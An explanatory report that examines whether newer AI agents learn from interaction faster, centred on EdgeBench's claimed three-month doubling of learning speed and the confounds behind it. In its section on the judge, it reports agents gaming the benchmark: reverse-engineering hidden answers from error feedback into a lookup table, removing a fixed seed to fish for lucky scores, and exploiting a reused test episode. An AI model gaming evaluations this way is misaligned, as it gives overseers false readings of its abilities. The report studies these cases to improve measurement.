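# Do newer AI models learn from interaction faster than earlier ones? Measuring learning speed and its trend across release dates

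## What it means for an AI agent to learn from interaction

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as running a program or submitting an answer, and seeing the result before choosing the next one. An agent can get better at a task while working on it, without being retrained. Whether newer models do this faster than older ones became disputed in July 2026. On 1 July, the research institute Epoch AI published *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), in which frontier models (those among the best on a given measure at their release) showed almost no sign of learning when they replayed an unfamiliar game up to 30 times. Six days later, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) reported that agents' learning speed had been doubling roughly every three months. Both groups had tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then among the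 strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In this report, an agent learns from interaction when it gets better at a task because of what it experienced while attempting it, without any change to the model's weights.

### Learning without training

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that determine how it turns input text into output text. After release, the weights normally stay fixed until the next version, so anything that changes between one attempt and the next has to come through the input. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build their own library of skills, starts from this premise.

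*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a test. The software runs the test, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. If the test failed, the model chooses its next step from a prompt that includes the error message, which can still affect a step fifty calls later.

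Engineers call the software surrounding a model the harness. It gives the model its tools, files and memory and keeps it running. The same model can learn well in one harness and badly in another, so any measured learning speed describes the model and harness together.

The prompt can grow only until it fills the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach this limit. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the long working history with a summary and the agent continues from there. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the model keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the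 five files it accessed most recently.

The model can't see information in later steps if the summary leaves it out. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) attempts to formalize compaction in response to this problem. The agent can work around the problem by keeping notes. In an example from Anthropic, Claude played Pokémon and kept tallies over thousands of game steps, mapped the regions it had explored, and noted which attacks worked against which opponents. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued playing.

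The effect of compaction depends on where the information is stored. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens on long programming and research tasks. Scores barely changed for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to tell, because the agents could reread their code and results on disk. But when the task was to rebuild a program from scratch, the opening prompt stated three rules against cheating that no file repeated. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. These rates are rough because that part of the experiment covered only two programs. A lesson that an agent works out during a task may be lost in the same way if the agent never writes it down.

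The way harnesses retain information is changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* came with an experimental Codex feature that keeps notes across context windows and leaves earlier windows searchable, so the model can look up a test result missing from its notes. A newer agent may therefore learn faster partly because its harness retains more information from earlier in the interaction.

Training sends experience down a different route. The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, writes both routes as one formula. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $s$ for the state of the harness (notes, memories, saved skills) and $e$ for the experience available at a given point. One step of learning is then

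$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n),$$

where $U_n$ is whatever procedure turns experience into changes. Training changes $\theta$. In an agent with frozen weights $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$, and all the learning sits in $s$.

An agent can use experience in its context on the very next attempt, but different experiences compete for limited room and every extra token takes computation. Experience stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, but updating the weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database. They scored the agent on each task before it could adapt to that task, so any improvement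 had to come from earlier ones. With no memory, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its own past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%. For this model, nearly all of the improvement was available without training. With past attempts in its context, the agent looked things up less, but it also picked up bad habits, often failing to inspect the current task or verify its work.

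In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had a frozen model serve simulated bank customers, attempting each task four times with an external memory that started empty. When the agent learned only whether each conversation had ended correctly, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When it also received the correct solution after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times as high as without memory. The first result is closer to what learning from interaction means. The second is less impressive than it looks, because the agent had already seen the answer when it retried a failed task, and because all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

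A model can improve its answers at run time without learning, for example by thinking longer about a question or by drafting twenty answers and picking the best. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes these methods from learning because they usually leave the system unchanged once it has answered.

### Level and gain

A learning curve plots an agent's score against the amount of interaction it has had, measured in hours, submissions or games. The curve starts at the first-attempt score, which is the score of the agent's first submission. This score only approximates what the agent could do before it learned anything, because the agent may run its own tests and fix its mistakes before it submits. Researchers often plot the best-so-far score, which is the highest score the agent has reached up to that point. Because this score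 can never fall, a lucky guess raises it permanently, while unlucky guesses don't show on the curve. The gain is the score at the end minus the score at the start.

Suppose two models each work for two hours on a task scored from 0 to 100. Model A's score rises from 40 on its first submission to 45, while Model B's rises from 10 to 30. Model A is the better choice for someone who needs a result within two hours, but Model B improved four times as much, gaining 20 points to A's 5.

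*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong system may score high without learning at all, while a weaker one improves steadily from a lower level. If each new model knows more at the start, final scores on a leaderboard will rise from release to release even if no model learns faster than the last.

One weakness of gain is that some points are harder to win than others. Going from 40 to 45 might take a real discovery, while going from 10 to 30 might only take fixing a file format. Another is that Model A starts higher, so it has less room to improve. Asawa and colleagues adjust for this second problem by dividing the gain by the headroom, which is the maximum score minus the score without experience. If we use first-attempt scores as the scores without experience, A gained 5 of 60 available points (8%) and B gained 20 of 90 (22%). B still improved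 more, but by a ratio of less than three to one, compared with four to one for raw gain.

### Three ways to state learning speed

Learning speed is how much an agent improves over a fixed amount of interaction. Researchers measure it, or something close to it, in three ways, which can rank the same two models differently.

The most direct way to measure learning speed is to fix the time and measure the gain. ByteDance Seed defines learning speed as the average score gain over two hours. This figure is easy to compute and compare, but it depends on the cutoff, so an agent that explores for two hours and then improves sharply gets a low number.

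One can also fix a target score and measure the time or number of actions needed to reach it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, use computing time to compare AI models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments. If the expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach some score and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive environments, uses actions instead of hours. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions the model used on each level with a human baseline. Any fixed target favors a model that starts with a higher score. Suppose the target is 30, and model A reaches it on its first submission while model B needs up to two hours. A looks far faster, although it has learned nothing during the task. If the target is 42 instead, B never reaches it.

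The remaining approach compares an agent that has practised with the same agent given no practice. Asawa and colleagues put each problem to an agent that keeps its history from earlier problems and to an identical agent that starts fresh, then subtract:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with experience}} - r_t^{\text{without}}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on problem $t$. The problem's difficulty and the model's prior knowledge affect both terms, so they cancel. The result can be negative, for example when old notes mislead the agent. Epoch AI later adopted a variant called the ablated learning score, described on its benchmark page *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. This is the agent's score after 10 or 18 games minus its score when it gets only two games and must do its best immediately. Of the three measures, this comes closest to isolating learning. It requires a second set of runs, and it measures how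 much a model learns, which indicates speed only if every model gets the same amount of practice.

### Exponential growth and the doubling time

A learning curve tracks a single run over hours. A claim that learning speed is growing is about a different curve, which plots each model's learning speed as a single point against its release date.

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Imagine four models, released three months apart, that gain 5, 10, 20 and 40 points in two hours. On ordinary axes these points bend upward ever more steeply. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 5 to 10 takes up as much space as the step from 20 to 40, and the points fall on a straight line. In symbols, with $L$ for learning speed and $t$ for release date,

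$$L(t) = L_0 e^{kt}, \qquad \ln L(t) = \ln L_0 + kt.$$

The slope of the line is $k$. Learning speed has doubled after a time $T$ for which $e^{kT} = 2$, and so

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{k} \approx \frac{0.693}{k}.$$

For the four imagined models, $\ln L$ rises from 1.61 to 3.69 in nine months, which gives a slope of 0.231 per month and a doubling time of 3.0 months. A log-linear fit draws the best straight line through the logarithms of real measurements. It assumes exponential growth, and it gives a doubling time for any set of rising points, even if their growth isn't exponential.

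Modest differences in doubling time compound quickly. Doubling every three months means a sixteenfold increase in a year, while doubling every six months means a fourfold increase. The formula also has limits when applied to learning. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so a model that gains nothing from practice, or gets worse, cannot appear on a logarithmic plot, and a series of such models has no doubling time. If the maximum score is 100, a gain of 40 points can double only once more, to 80, before exponential growth has to end.

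### Why the rate matters

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. Epoch AI observes that this becomes harder if a model can learn unfamiliar tasks as it works, since it could acquire a dangerous ability after release. Tests of useful work have the same problem, because a model that does a job poorly on its first day might do it well after a month.

Forecasts of AI progress also depend on how fast models are improving at experimental research. Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their own estimate of this rate into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. The median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of a runaway in which better research judgement alone keeps accelerating AI progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and the results hold only if the recent trend continues and their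 eight tasks reflect what research at the leading laboratories requires.

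## EdgeBench: the finding that learning speed doubles every three months

The three-month doubling comes from a two-hour experiment on 18 tasks. ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of the Chinese company ByteDance, took those tasks from a much larger benchmark it had built for runs of half a day or more. Most of *EdgeBench* deals with the long runs and a curve that describes them, while the trend across model releases takes up about a page.

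### The tasks and the judge

EdgeBench has 134 tasks in six families, chosen because no current agent can finish them perfectly and because agents can score higher by improving earlier attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in every family after 12 hours, and its scores (out of 100) show how much room for improvement remains.

| Family | Tasks | Example | Opus 4.8 after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
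| Science and machine learning | 39 | Work out where a pollutant entered an aquifer from a few noisy wells | 48.5 |
| Systems and software engineering | 36 | Rewrite the version-control program Git in another language, with identical behavior | 67.4 |
| Combinatorial optimization | 19 | Route delivery vehicles that must arrive within set time windows | 36.5 |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | Draw up a brand's annual plan | 47.0 |
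| Formal mathematics | 13 | Complete a computer-checked proof of a case of Fermat's Last Theorem | 55.0 |
| Games and simulators | 8 | Write a program that plays the dungeon game NetHack | 39.3 |

For tasks with a record of human effort, experts spent an average of 57.2 hours per task and 320 hours on the longest. The researchers left out tasks that depend mainly on reading images or operating a graphical interface, because a model might fail those through weak image recognition rather than weak learning. According to the *EdgeBench* announcement, they built more than 90% of the tasks from scratch, which lowers the chance that a model saw a solution during training. They have published 51 of the 134 tasks.

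An agent gets two kinds of feedback. In its own workspace, it can run programs, tests and simulations as often as time allows. To find out its real score, it has to submit its work to a judge, which runs in a separate container (a sealed-off software environment) that the agent can't open. The judge applies hidden tests or a private marking scheme and returns the feedback the task allows, which may be a score, a verdict on each test or a diagnosis of what went wrong. On a routing task, for instance, the agent might tune its program on practice cases, then learn from the judge how the program does on unseen cases.

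To record progress between submissions, the harness also copies the agent's workspace at fixed intervals and has the judge score the copy without telling the agent. If the agent stops early or the connection to the model fails, the harness restarts the agent.

Feedback that is too detailed can reveal the answers. While building the benchmark, the researchers saw this happen with an agent that had to simulate a fluid flowing past a cylinder. The judge returned the error on each test case, and over more than 400 submissions the agent used the errors to work out the hidden answers. It put them in a lookup table that scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used physics scored 0.165. Another agent, on the NetHack task, removed a fixed random seed from its program because more variable results gave it a better chance of one lucky high score. The best of its 311 submissions scored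 1,501, and the average was 484. A third agent, training a simulated robot to walk, found that the judge always used the same test episode. It reached a return of 301.5 on that episode and about 12 over 100 others.

All three agents raised their scores through interaction and in a sense learned something, but not the skill that the researchers wanted to measure. ByteDance Seed revised or dropped the affected tasks, reduced feedback that revealed too much, limited how often agents could submit, and switched to several hidden seeds for tasks with random outcomes. It acknowledges that these measures don't stop every such trick. The published results exclude all three cases.

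In the main experiment, five models each worked on all 134 tasks three times, for 12 hours each time. That makes 402 runs per model and about 24,000 hours of work across the five models, out of some 38,000 in the whole study. The two GPT models ran in Codex and the other three in Claude Code. The scores below are averages over all the tasks.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours | Points added after hour 2 |
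|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

Four of the five models had about three quarters of their final score after two hours. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 70% of its final score by then, and over the next ten hours it added almost as many points as GPT-5.5. So GLM-5.1 looks further behind GPT-5.5 as a learner in the trend study's two-hour window than it does in the later hours.

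### One run on the gravitational-wave task

ByteDance Seed traced one 12-hour run submission by submission. GPT-5.5, working in Codex without internet access, had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, which came from the merger of two black holes. It started from the raw measurements of the two LIGO detectors, at Hanford and Livingston. The judge scored five outputs. The waveforms from the two detectors counted for 15% each, and the spectrograms (charts of how the signal's frequencies change over time) for 20% each. The speed and separation of the black holes counted for the remaining 30%.

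The agent's first valid submission scored 42.8. Its pipeline produced all five outputs, some of them badly, and the judge's feedback showed that its estimate of the black holes' motion was weak. The agent replaced a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency, and the total score rose to about 47 within its first 11 submissions.

The agent then worked on the waveforms. Direct repairs failed, so it split the mismatch into smaller problems: which reference to anchor the signal to, where in time to look for the merger, and how to align the two detectors. Seven of its 40 submissions on these problems brought useful improvements, and it reached 52.3 by the fourth hour.

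The largest jump in the total score came between hours four and five. Further work on the signal processing was no longer raising the score, and the component scores showed that the most room for improvement was in the black holes' motion. The agent kept the rest of the pipeline and calibrated the masses in its model of the two black holes. Over 17 submissions, the motion score rose from 64.2 to 89.0. That score makes up 30% of the total, so the gain accounts for the whole 7.4-point rise in the total, from 52.3 to 59.7.

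For the rest of the run, the agent kept this model unchanged and worked on the remaining errors, mainly in the Hanford waveform, whose score rose from roughly 47 to 95. The final total score was 67.0. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points.

This is a fairly clear case of learning from interaction, since the later submissions built on what the earlier ones had revealed. But the agent didn't learn to do the whole analysis well. The Livingston waveform finished at 57.1 and both spectrograms below 45. Much of the late gain came from shifting the Hanford waveform in time and fitting it to reduce the remaining error. ByteDance Seed concluded that calibration and parameter search produced a substantial score but not a coherent analysis.

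A two-hour measurement would have missed most of this gain. The best score was around 50 after the first hour and stayed at or below 52.3 until the fourth, so the gain at two hours was between 7 and 10 points, compared with 24 by the end.

### The curve through the averages

Progress on a single task tends to come in jumps. On a computer-checked proof that a version of set theory called New Foundations is consistent, GLM-5.1 averaged 5.1 points after six hours and 21.9 after eight. When the researchers averaged a model's runs over all 134 tasks, the jumps largely cancelled out and left a smooth curve. They described it with a log-sigmoid, a curve that has an S shape when time is on a logarithmic scale:

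$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the average best-so-far score after $t$ hours, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling. The exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply the score rises around $t_{\text{mid}}$. At four times $t_{\text{mid}}$, the score is 80% of the ceiling if $\beta = 1$ but only 67% if $\beta = 0.5$.

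Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. A curve with a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.93 comes close, giving 38.6 and 50.9. GLM-5.1 scored 26.0 and 37.4, and a curve with a ceiling of 63, a midpoint of 4.8 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.44 fits equally well, giving 25.5 and 37.8. The weaker model has the higher ceiling in these fits, but its scores were still climbing at a fair pace when the runs ended, and 12 hours of data do little to show where they would level off. ByteDance Seed itself warns against treating the ceiling, $S_{\max}$, as an absolute limit.

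$\beta$ is also not the learning speed used in the trend study, although it can look like a learning speed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fitted curve has a ceiling of 34, a midpoint of 0.9 hours, and the same $\beta$ as the curve for Opus 4.8. The two curves have nearly the same shape, but one is much lower than the other.

The researchers measured how well the curve fits with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the averaged scores that the curve accounts for. $R^2$ averages 0.998 across the five models. It is at least 0.993 in the longer runs, which lasted 28 hours (80 tasks, four models) and 72 hours (18 tasks, two models).

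These numbers are less remarkable than they look, because averaging many best-so-far curves gives a smooth, rising line that almost any S-curve with three adjustable parameters would follow closely. In the researchers' own comparison, the log-sigmoid missed the averaged scores by 0.390 points (root-mean-square error, on the 100-point scale), and three other S-curves, the log-probit, the log-Gompertz and the Weibull, missed by 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404. Only a straight line in logarithmic time, which has one parameter fewer, fit clearly worse, at 0.717. The data show that progress levels off but don't establish which S-curve is right. ByteDance Seed concedes this and prefers the log-sigmoid on theoretical grounds.

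The near-tie with the Weibull curve matters most for the question of learning because, in the simplest case, we would expect that curve from an agent that makes independent attempts, learns nothing from them and keeps the best. The shape of the averaged scores is therefore weak evidence that agents learn at all. ByteDance Seed has better evidence from a separate experiment, in which one continuous run beat a series of fresh starts with the same total time.

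As a stricter test than fit, the researchers fitted each model's curve to the first 6.5 hours only and used it to forecast the rest of the 12 hours. The root-mean-square error of the forecasts was less than 1.0 point for all five models. That is good, but the scores changed little in this period. Between hours 6 and 12 they rose by 2.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 4.5 for GLM-5.1, with the others in between, so even a forecast of no further progress would have been off by only a few points. GPT-5.4's scores deviated from its forecast, possibly because its service had more interruptions in the second half of the runs.

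To explain the curve, ByteDance Seed imagines a task's score as many small units, such as tests passed or lemmas proved, linked in a network. Winning one unit makes its neighbors easier to win, as a program that runs at all makes debugging possible. Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that the agent has won so far. New points then come at a rate proportional to $x$, which is what the agent has to build on, multiplied by $1-x$, which is what remains. A second assumption concerns time. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching, the difficulty an agent can reach grows with the logarithm of the hours it has spent. Together these give

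$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta x(1-x),$$

and the log-sigmoid is the solution. For the average over many tasks to follow the same curve, the tasks also need similar midpoints and similar speeds, and the networks can't have serious bottlenecks. ByteDance Seed presents this as one mechanism that would produce the curve. The networks are hypothetical, so the good fit is no direct evidence for them, and the doubling claim doesn't depend on them.

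### The trend across release dates

To compare models by release date, the researchers used the average two-hour gain instead of the log-sigmoid. To avoid mistaking a newer model's greater knowledge for faster learning, they chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored similarly, averaging 6.87 ± 0.97. Because every model starts near 7, a higher score after two hours is harder to attribute to a head start. A model's gain is also roughly its two-hour score minus 7, so ranking the models by learning speed is nearly the same as ranking them by two-hour score.

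Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 54 runs and 108 hours per model. As in the main experiment, the GPT models ran in Codex and all others in Claude Code. The models were released between September 2025 and May 2026, according to ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* project page. The researchers chose September 2025 as the starting point because they think that is when frontier systems became able to work on their own for long stretches.

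EdgeBench plots each model's two-hour gain on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line to the top two models at each date. Other models appear on the chart but don't affect the line. The paper's text doesn't give the number of fitted points, but there can't be very many, because the releases span only nine months. The text names only two models on the trend, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex from September 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026.

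GPT-5.5 gained roughly eight times as many points in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had released 221 days earlier. A model that starts near 7 can gain at most about 93 points, so GPT-5-Codex must have gained fewer than 12. The trend starts from this small gain, and an error of a point or two in it would change the ratio noticeably.

An eightfold rise is three doublings, so these two models alone imply a doubling time of

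$$T = \frac{221 \text{ days}}{\log_2 8} = \frac{221}{3} \approx 74 \text{ days},$$

or 2.4 months. The line through all the leaders gives about three months. The two figures sound close, but they imply quite different growth. At one doubling every three months, learning speed would have risen a little more than fivefold in 221 days, not eightfold. Over a full year, a 74-day doubling time means about a 31-fold increase, nearly twice the sixteenfold rise of the three-month trend.

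Rounding in the "roughly eightfold" doesn't explain the gap, since a ratio of 7.5 would still give a doubling time of 76 days. The gap must arise because GPT-5.5 sits higher relative to the line than GPT-5-Codex does. The choice of end point also matters. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, 34 days after the end of the 221-day span. If it had gained as much as GPT-5.5 on the 18 tasks, the same eightfold rise would have taken 255 days, and the doubling time would be 85 days. The three-month figure is the better summary because it uses all the leading models, not just a pair.

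The precision of that figure is unclear. ByteDance Seed drew a 95% confidence band around the line, but the text gives no numerical interval for the doubling time, so readers can't tell whether the data would also fit two months or five. The wording also varies slightly. In the paper, learning speed doubles approximately every three months, while in the *EdgeBench* announcement the speed of the most advanced models "approaches a doubling every three months".

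ByteDance Seed concludes that newer agents learn more from each interaction and don't just make more attempts. On the same 18 tasks, later models turned a larger share of their submissions into a new best score. Submitting more often could also help a model gain more in two hours, because it gets more chances at a high score. Newer GPT models did submit more often than older ones, but models from other developers showed no such pattern.

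The data rule out more submissions as the explanation for the whole rise, but not for part of it. Both models in the eightfold comparison come from the GPT family, where submissions became more frequent, so some of that particular rise may come from extra attempts.

The share of submissions that set a new best is also a crude indicator of learning, because an improvement of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of ten points. In the 12-hour runs on all 134 tasks, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of the five models but finished 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5, though it submitted less often.

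ByteDance Seed doesn't appear to have added newer models to the trend since July. In late August 2026, the *EdgeBench* project page still gave May 2026 as the end of the range. Newer models would be a good test of the trend. If learning speed kept doubling every three months, the leading model of November 2026 should gain four times as many points in two hours as the leading model of May. On these 18 tasks, a fourfold increase is possible only if the May model gained less than about 23 points, because scores can't exceed 100.

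## Whether the rise in EdgeBench gains is faster learning

Even if the trend is accurate, and GPT-5.5 gained about eight times as many points in two hours on the 18 tasks as GPT-5-Codex, better learning is only one possible explanation. A newer model could also gain more because it knew more at the start, had more chances at a lucky score, ran on faster servers or worked in better software. We can roughly estimate the size of some of these effects from the published data, but not all of them.

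### What a first attempt doesn't show

ByteDance Seed chose the 18 tasks because the models' first scores on them were similar. The *EdgeBench* announcement says the aim was to minimize interference from prior knowledge. ByteDance Seed was right not to claim that it had removed this interference, because a first score of about 7 out of 100 mostly means that no model had a good solution yet.

An agent may submit a quick baseline first to see what the judge returns. Two agents asked to speed up a slow program might both start with the same slow, correct version and get the same score, even if one knows five suitable tricks and the other knows none. Over the next two hours, the agent that knows the tricks tries them and its score rises, though it has learned from the judge only which ones helped most. Choosing tasks with low first scores may even make this problem worse. If a task gives almost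 no points until a whole pipeline works, every model starts with a low score, however much it knows, and the task is selected.

Some evidence suggests that improvement within a run draws heavily on what the model already knew. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven frontier models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, then used language models to judge each model's best solution to each task. Only three of the 252 solutions counted as novel, and the strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques.

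An agent that replaces one textbook method with another because a test failed has still learned something from the test. But a model that knows more methods can do more with the same feedback, and newer models probably know more. ByteDance Seed observed that later models turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores, but a better-informed model would do that too, so the observation doesn't distinguish faster learning from greater prior knowledge. Prior knowledge probably accounts for some of the rise in EdgeBench gains, but nobody has measured how much.

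### Luck, and work that survives

A best-so-far score also rises by luck, at a rate that depends on the task. If an agent's scores are normally distributed around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 10 submissions beats that mean by about 7.7 points on average and the best of 40 by about 10.8, so four times as many tries increase the gain by only about 40%. But if each try has a small, fixed chance $p$ of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. This is close to $kp$ when $kp$ is small, so four times as many tries bring nearly four times the expected gain. On such tasks, an agent that only submits more often would look like a much faster learner.

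To test whether an agent's gains over a run come from luck, ByteDance Seed ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two conditions. In one, the agent worked continuously for 12 hours and kept its files and the feedback it had received. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, and the harness wiped everything between them. *EdgeBench* reports that the continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

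The restart scores for shorter times are averages over every possible choice of attempts. For four hours, for example, the researchers averaged the better score from each of the 15 possible pairs. The 12-hour restart score of 36.1 uses all six attempts, so it comes from only one set per task, while 43.0 averages three runs per task. The 6.9-point gap is therefore somewhat uncertain, but it is good evidence that luck from repeated attempts doesn't explain Opus 4.8's 12-hour scores.

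The 6.9-point difference is weaker evidence of learning because the continuous run also keeps its unfinished work. An agent that has rewritten half of a large program can go straight on to the other half, while an agent starting afresh has to write the first half again. The difference therefore reflects both learning and saved work, and the experiment gives no way to separate them.

Another result in *EdgeBench* suggests that the files matter a great deal. *EdgeBench* also tested 14 tasks with a setup called the Ralph loop, in which the harness starts a new agent at least every two hours. The new agent has no memory of the conversation, but it inherits the workspace and a progress file with notes and the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 scored 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 in one continuing session, and GPT-5.4 scored 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 without it, so losing the conversation did no visible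 harm when the files were kept.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, went further and built a research system in which no agent carries its conversation from one call to the next. The harness stores candidate solutions and their measured results, and gives each new agent only what it needs. On every task they tried, it outperformed three recent systems, two of which rely on long-running agent sessions. But a record of measured results is experience as well as saved work, so this comparison doesn't settle how much of the 6.9 points came from learning.

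The restart experiment has two further limits as evidence about the trend across releases. First, the fresh attempts lasted two hours, the same window in which ByteDance Seed measures learning speed. During those two hours, both conditions consist of one agent working on one task from scratch, so comparing them can't show whether the gains come from learning or from repeated tries. Second, the experiment covers only one model. Even if experience adds 6.9 points to Opus 4.8's score, it might have added just as much to the score of a model from September 2025.

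Other researchers have found that the advantage of continuing can disappear. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures performance as an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The paper proves that the rating of a solver that makes independent attempts and keeps the best rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. On four sets of open-ended problems, the ratings of agents such as Claude Code and Codex rose no faster than this after their first few compactions. The ratings of expert human programmers did rise faster, on contest problems with the same judge as the agents.

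On one packing puzzle, with 100 million tokens available, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. A 264-point lead corresponds to winning about 82% of the time. Ten short sessions did worst, so accumulated experience helped up to a point and then hurt. This doesn't necessarily contradict the EdgeBench result, because ByteDance Seed ran Opus 4.8 mostly with a million-token context window, which would have delayed compaction. Also, if the slowdown starts only after several compactions, it matters more for the 12-hour curves than for the two-hour gains.

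### Two hours on the clock

EdgeBench gives every model the same number of hours, not the same number of steps. As Zhang and colleagues point out, wall-clock time depends on how fast the model answers, how long the evaluator runs, and the overhead of the system. An agent whose model answers twice as fast can run more tests in two hours, so it will probably gain more even if it learns the same amount from each test.

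The hourly scores in *EdgeBench* allow a rough estimate of how much a model's speed matters. GPT-5.4 averaged 29.7 points over all 134 tasks after two hours and 34.0 after four. If everything in its runs had gone twice as fast, it would have scored 34.0 after two hours, closing 60% of the gap to GPT-5.5's 36.8. The real effect of a faster model would be smaller, because simulations, training jobs and the judge don't speed up with it. In the gravitational-wave run, the agent also had to wait 120 seconds between submissions, so it couldn't have made more than about 60 in two hours, however fast the model was.

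ByteDance Seed argues that a benchmark for long tasks should reflect server reliability, because agents in real use depend on the same servers. That is fair for someone choosing an agent, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to know whether models have become better learners, since a company can speed up its servers without changing the model.

Agents can also save time by working in parallel. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of worker agents from one to 15, elapsed time fell by a factor of about seven. They note that coding agents increasingly have a built-in way to start helper agents, so a newer agent might look faster in elapsed time only because it divides up the work. The effect seems modest on EdgeBench. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compares a single agent with organizations of several agents on 49 of the tasks. The best organization overtook the single agent after roughly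 0.4 hours, but the final differences were small.

For the 18-task study, ByteDance Seed reports submission counts but not token counts. Outside the GPT family, newer models didn't submit more often, which is weak evidence against faster servers being the main cause of the rise. But an agent can run dozens of local tests between submissions, which the count doesn't include.

### The harness and the context window

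The GPT models ran in Codex and all the others in Claude Code, so comparing the two groups is partly a comparison of harnesses. Estimates of how much the harness affects results vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

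The effect was smaller on the pharmacology tasks of *TxBench-PP* (2026), where a lean harness called Pi scored 4.4 percentage points higher than Claude Code and 5.5 higher than Codex with the same models. Upgrading from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 within Pi raised the score by 4.6 points, so the choice of harness mattered about as much as that upgrade.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the harness changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points and the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. The difference in tokens is the bigger concern for EdgeBench, because a wasteful harness can still reach the answer when there is plenty of time but will look slow when the measurement stops after two hours.

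On the other hand, Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in both Claude Code and its native harness, on tasks much like those in EdgeBench. GPT-5.5's results were steadier from run to run in the native harness, but its best result out of three and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The two models in the trend study's eightfold comparison also both ran in Codex, so a switch between Codex and Claude Code can't explain the difference between them.

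The harness could still change the slope of the fitted line, because the line is fitted to the logarithms of the gains. Five extra points would nearly double a gain of 6 but raise a gain of 50 by only a tenth, so the weakest models on the trend are the most sensitive to the software around them. Weaker models may also benefit more from extra help. On the same 14 tasks as the Ralph loop, *EdgeBench* tested a mode in which the agent sets itself a goal and keeps it active until it has checked the result. GPT-5.4 rose from 26.1 to 31.8 and GPT-5.5 only from 42.6 to 43.1, which cut the gap from 16.5 points to 11.3. This evidence is weak, because two of the 14 tasks account for more than four fifths of GPT-5.4's improvement.

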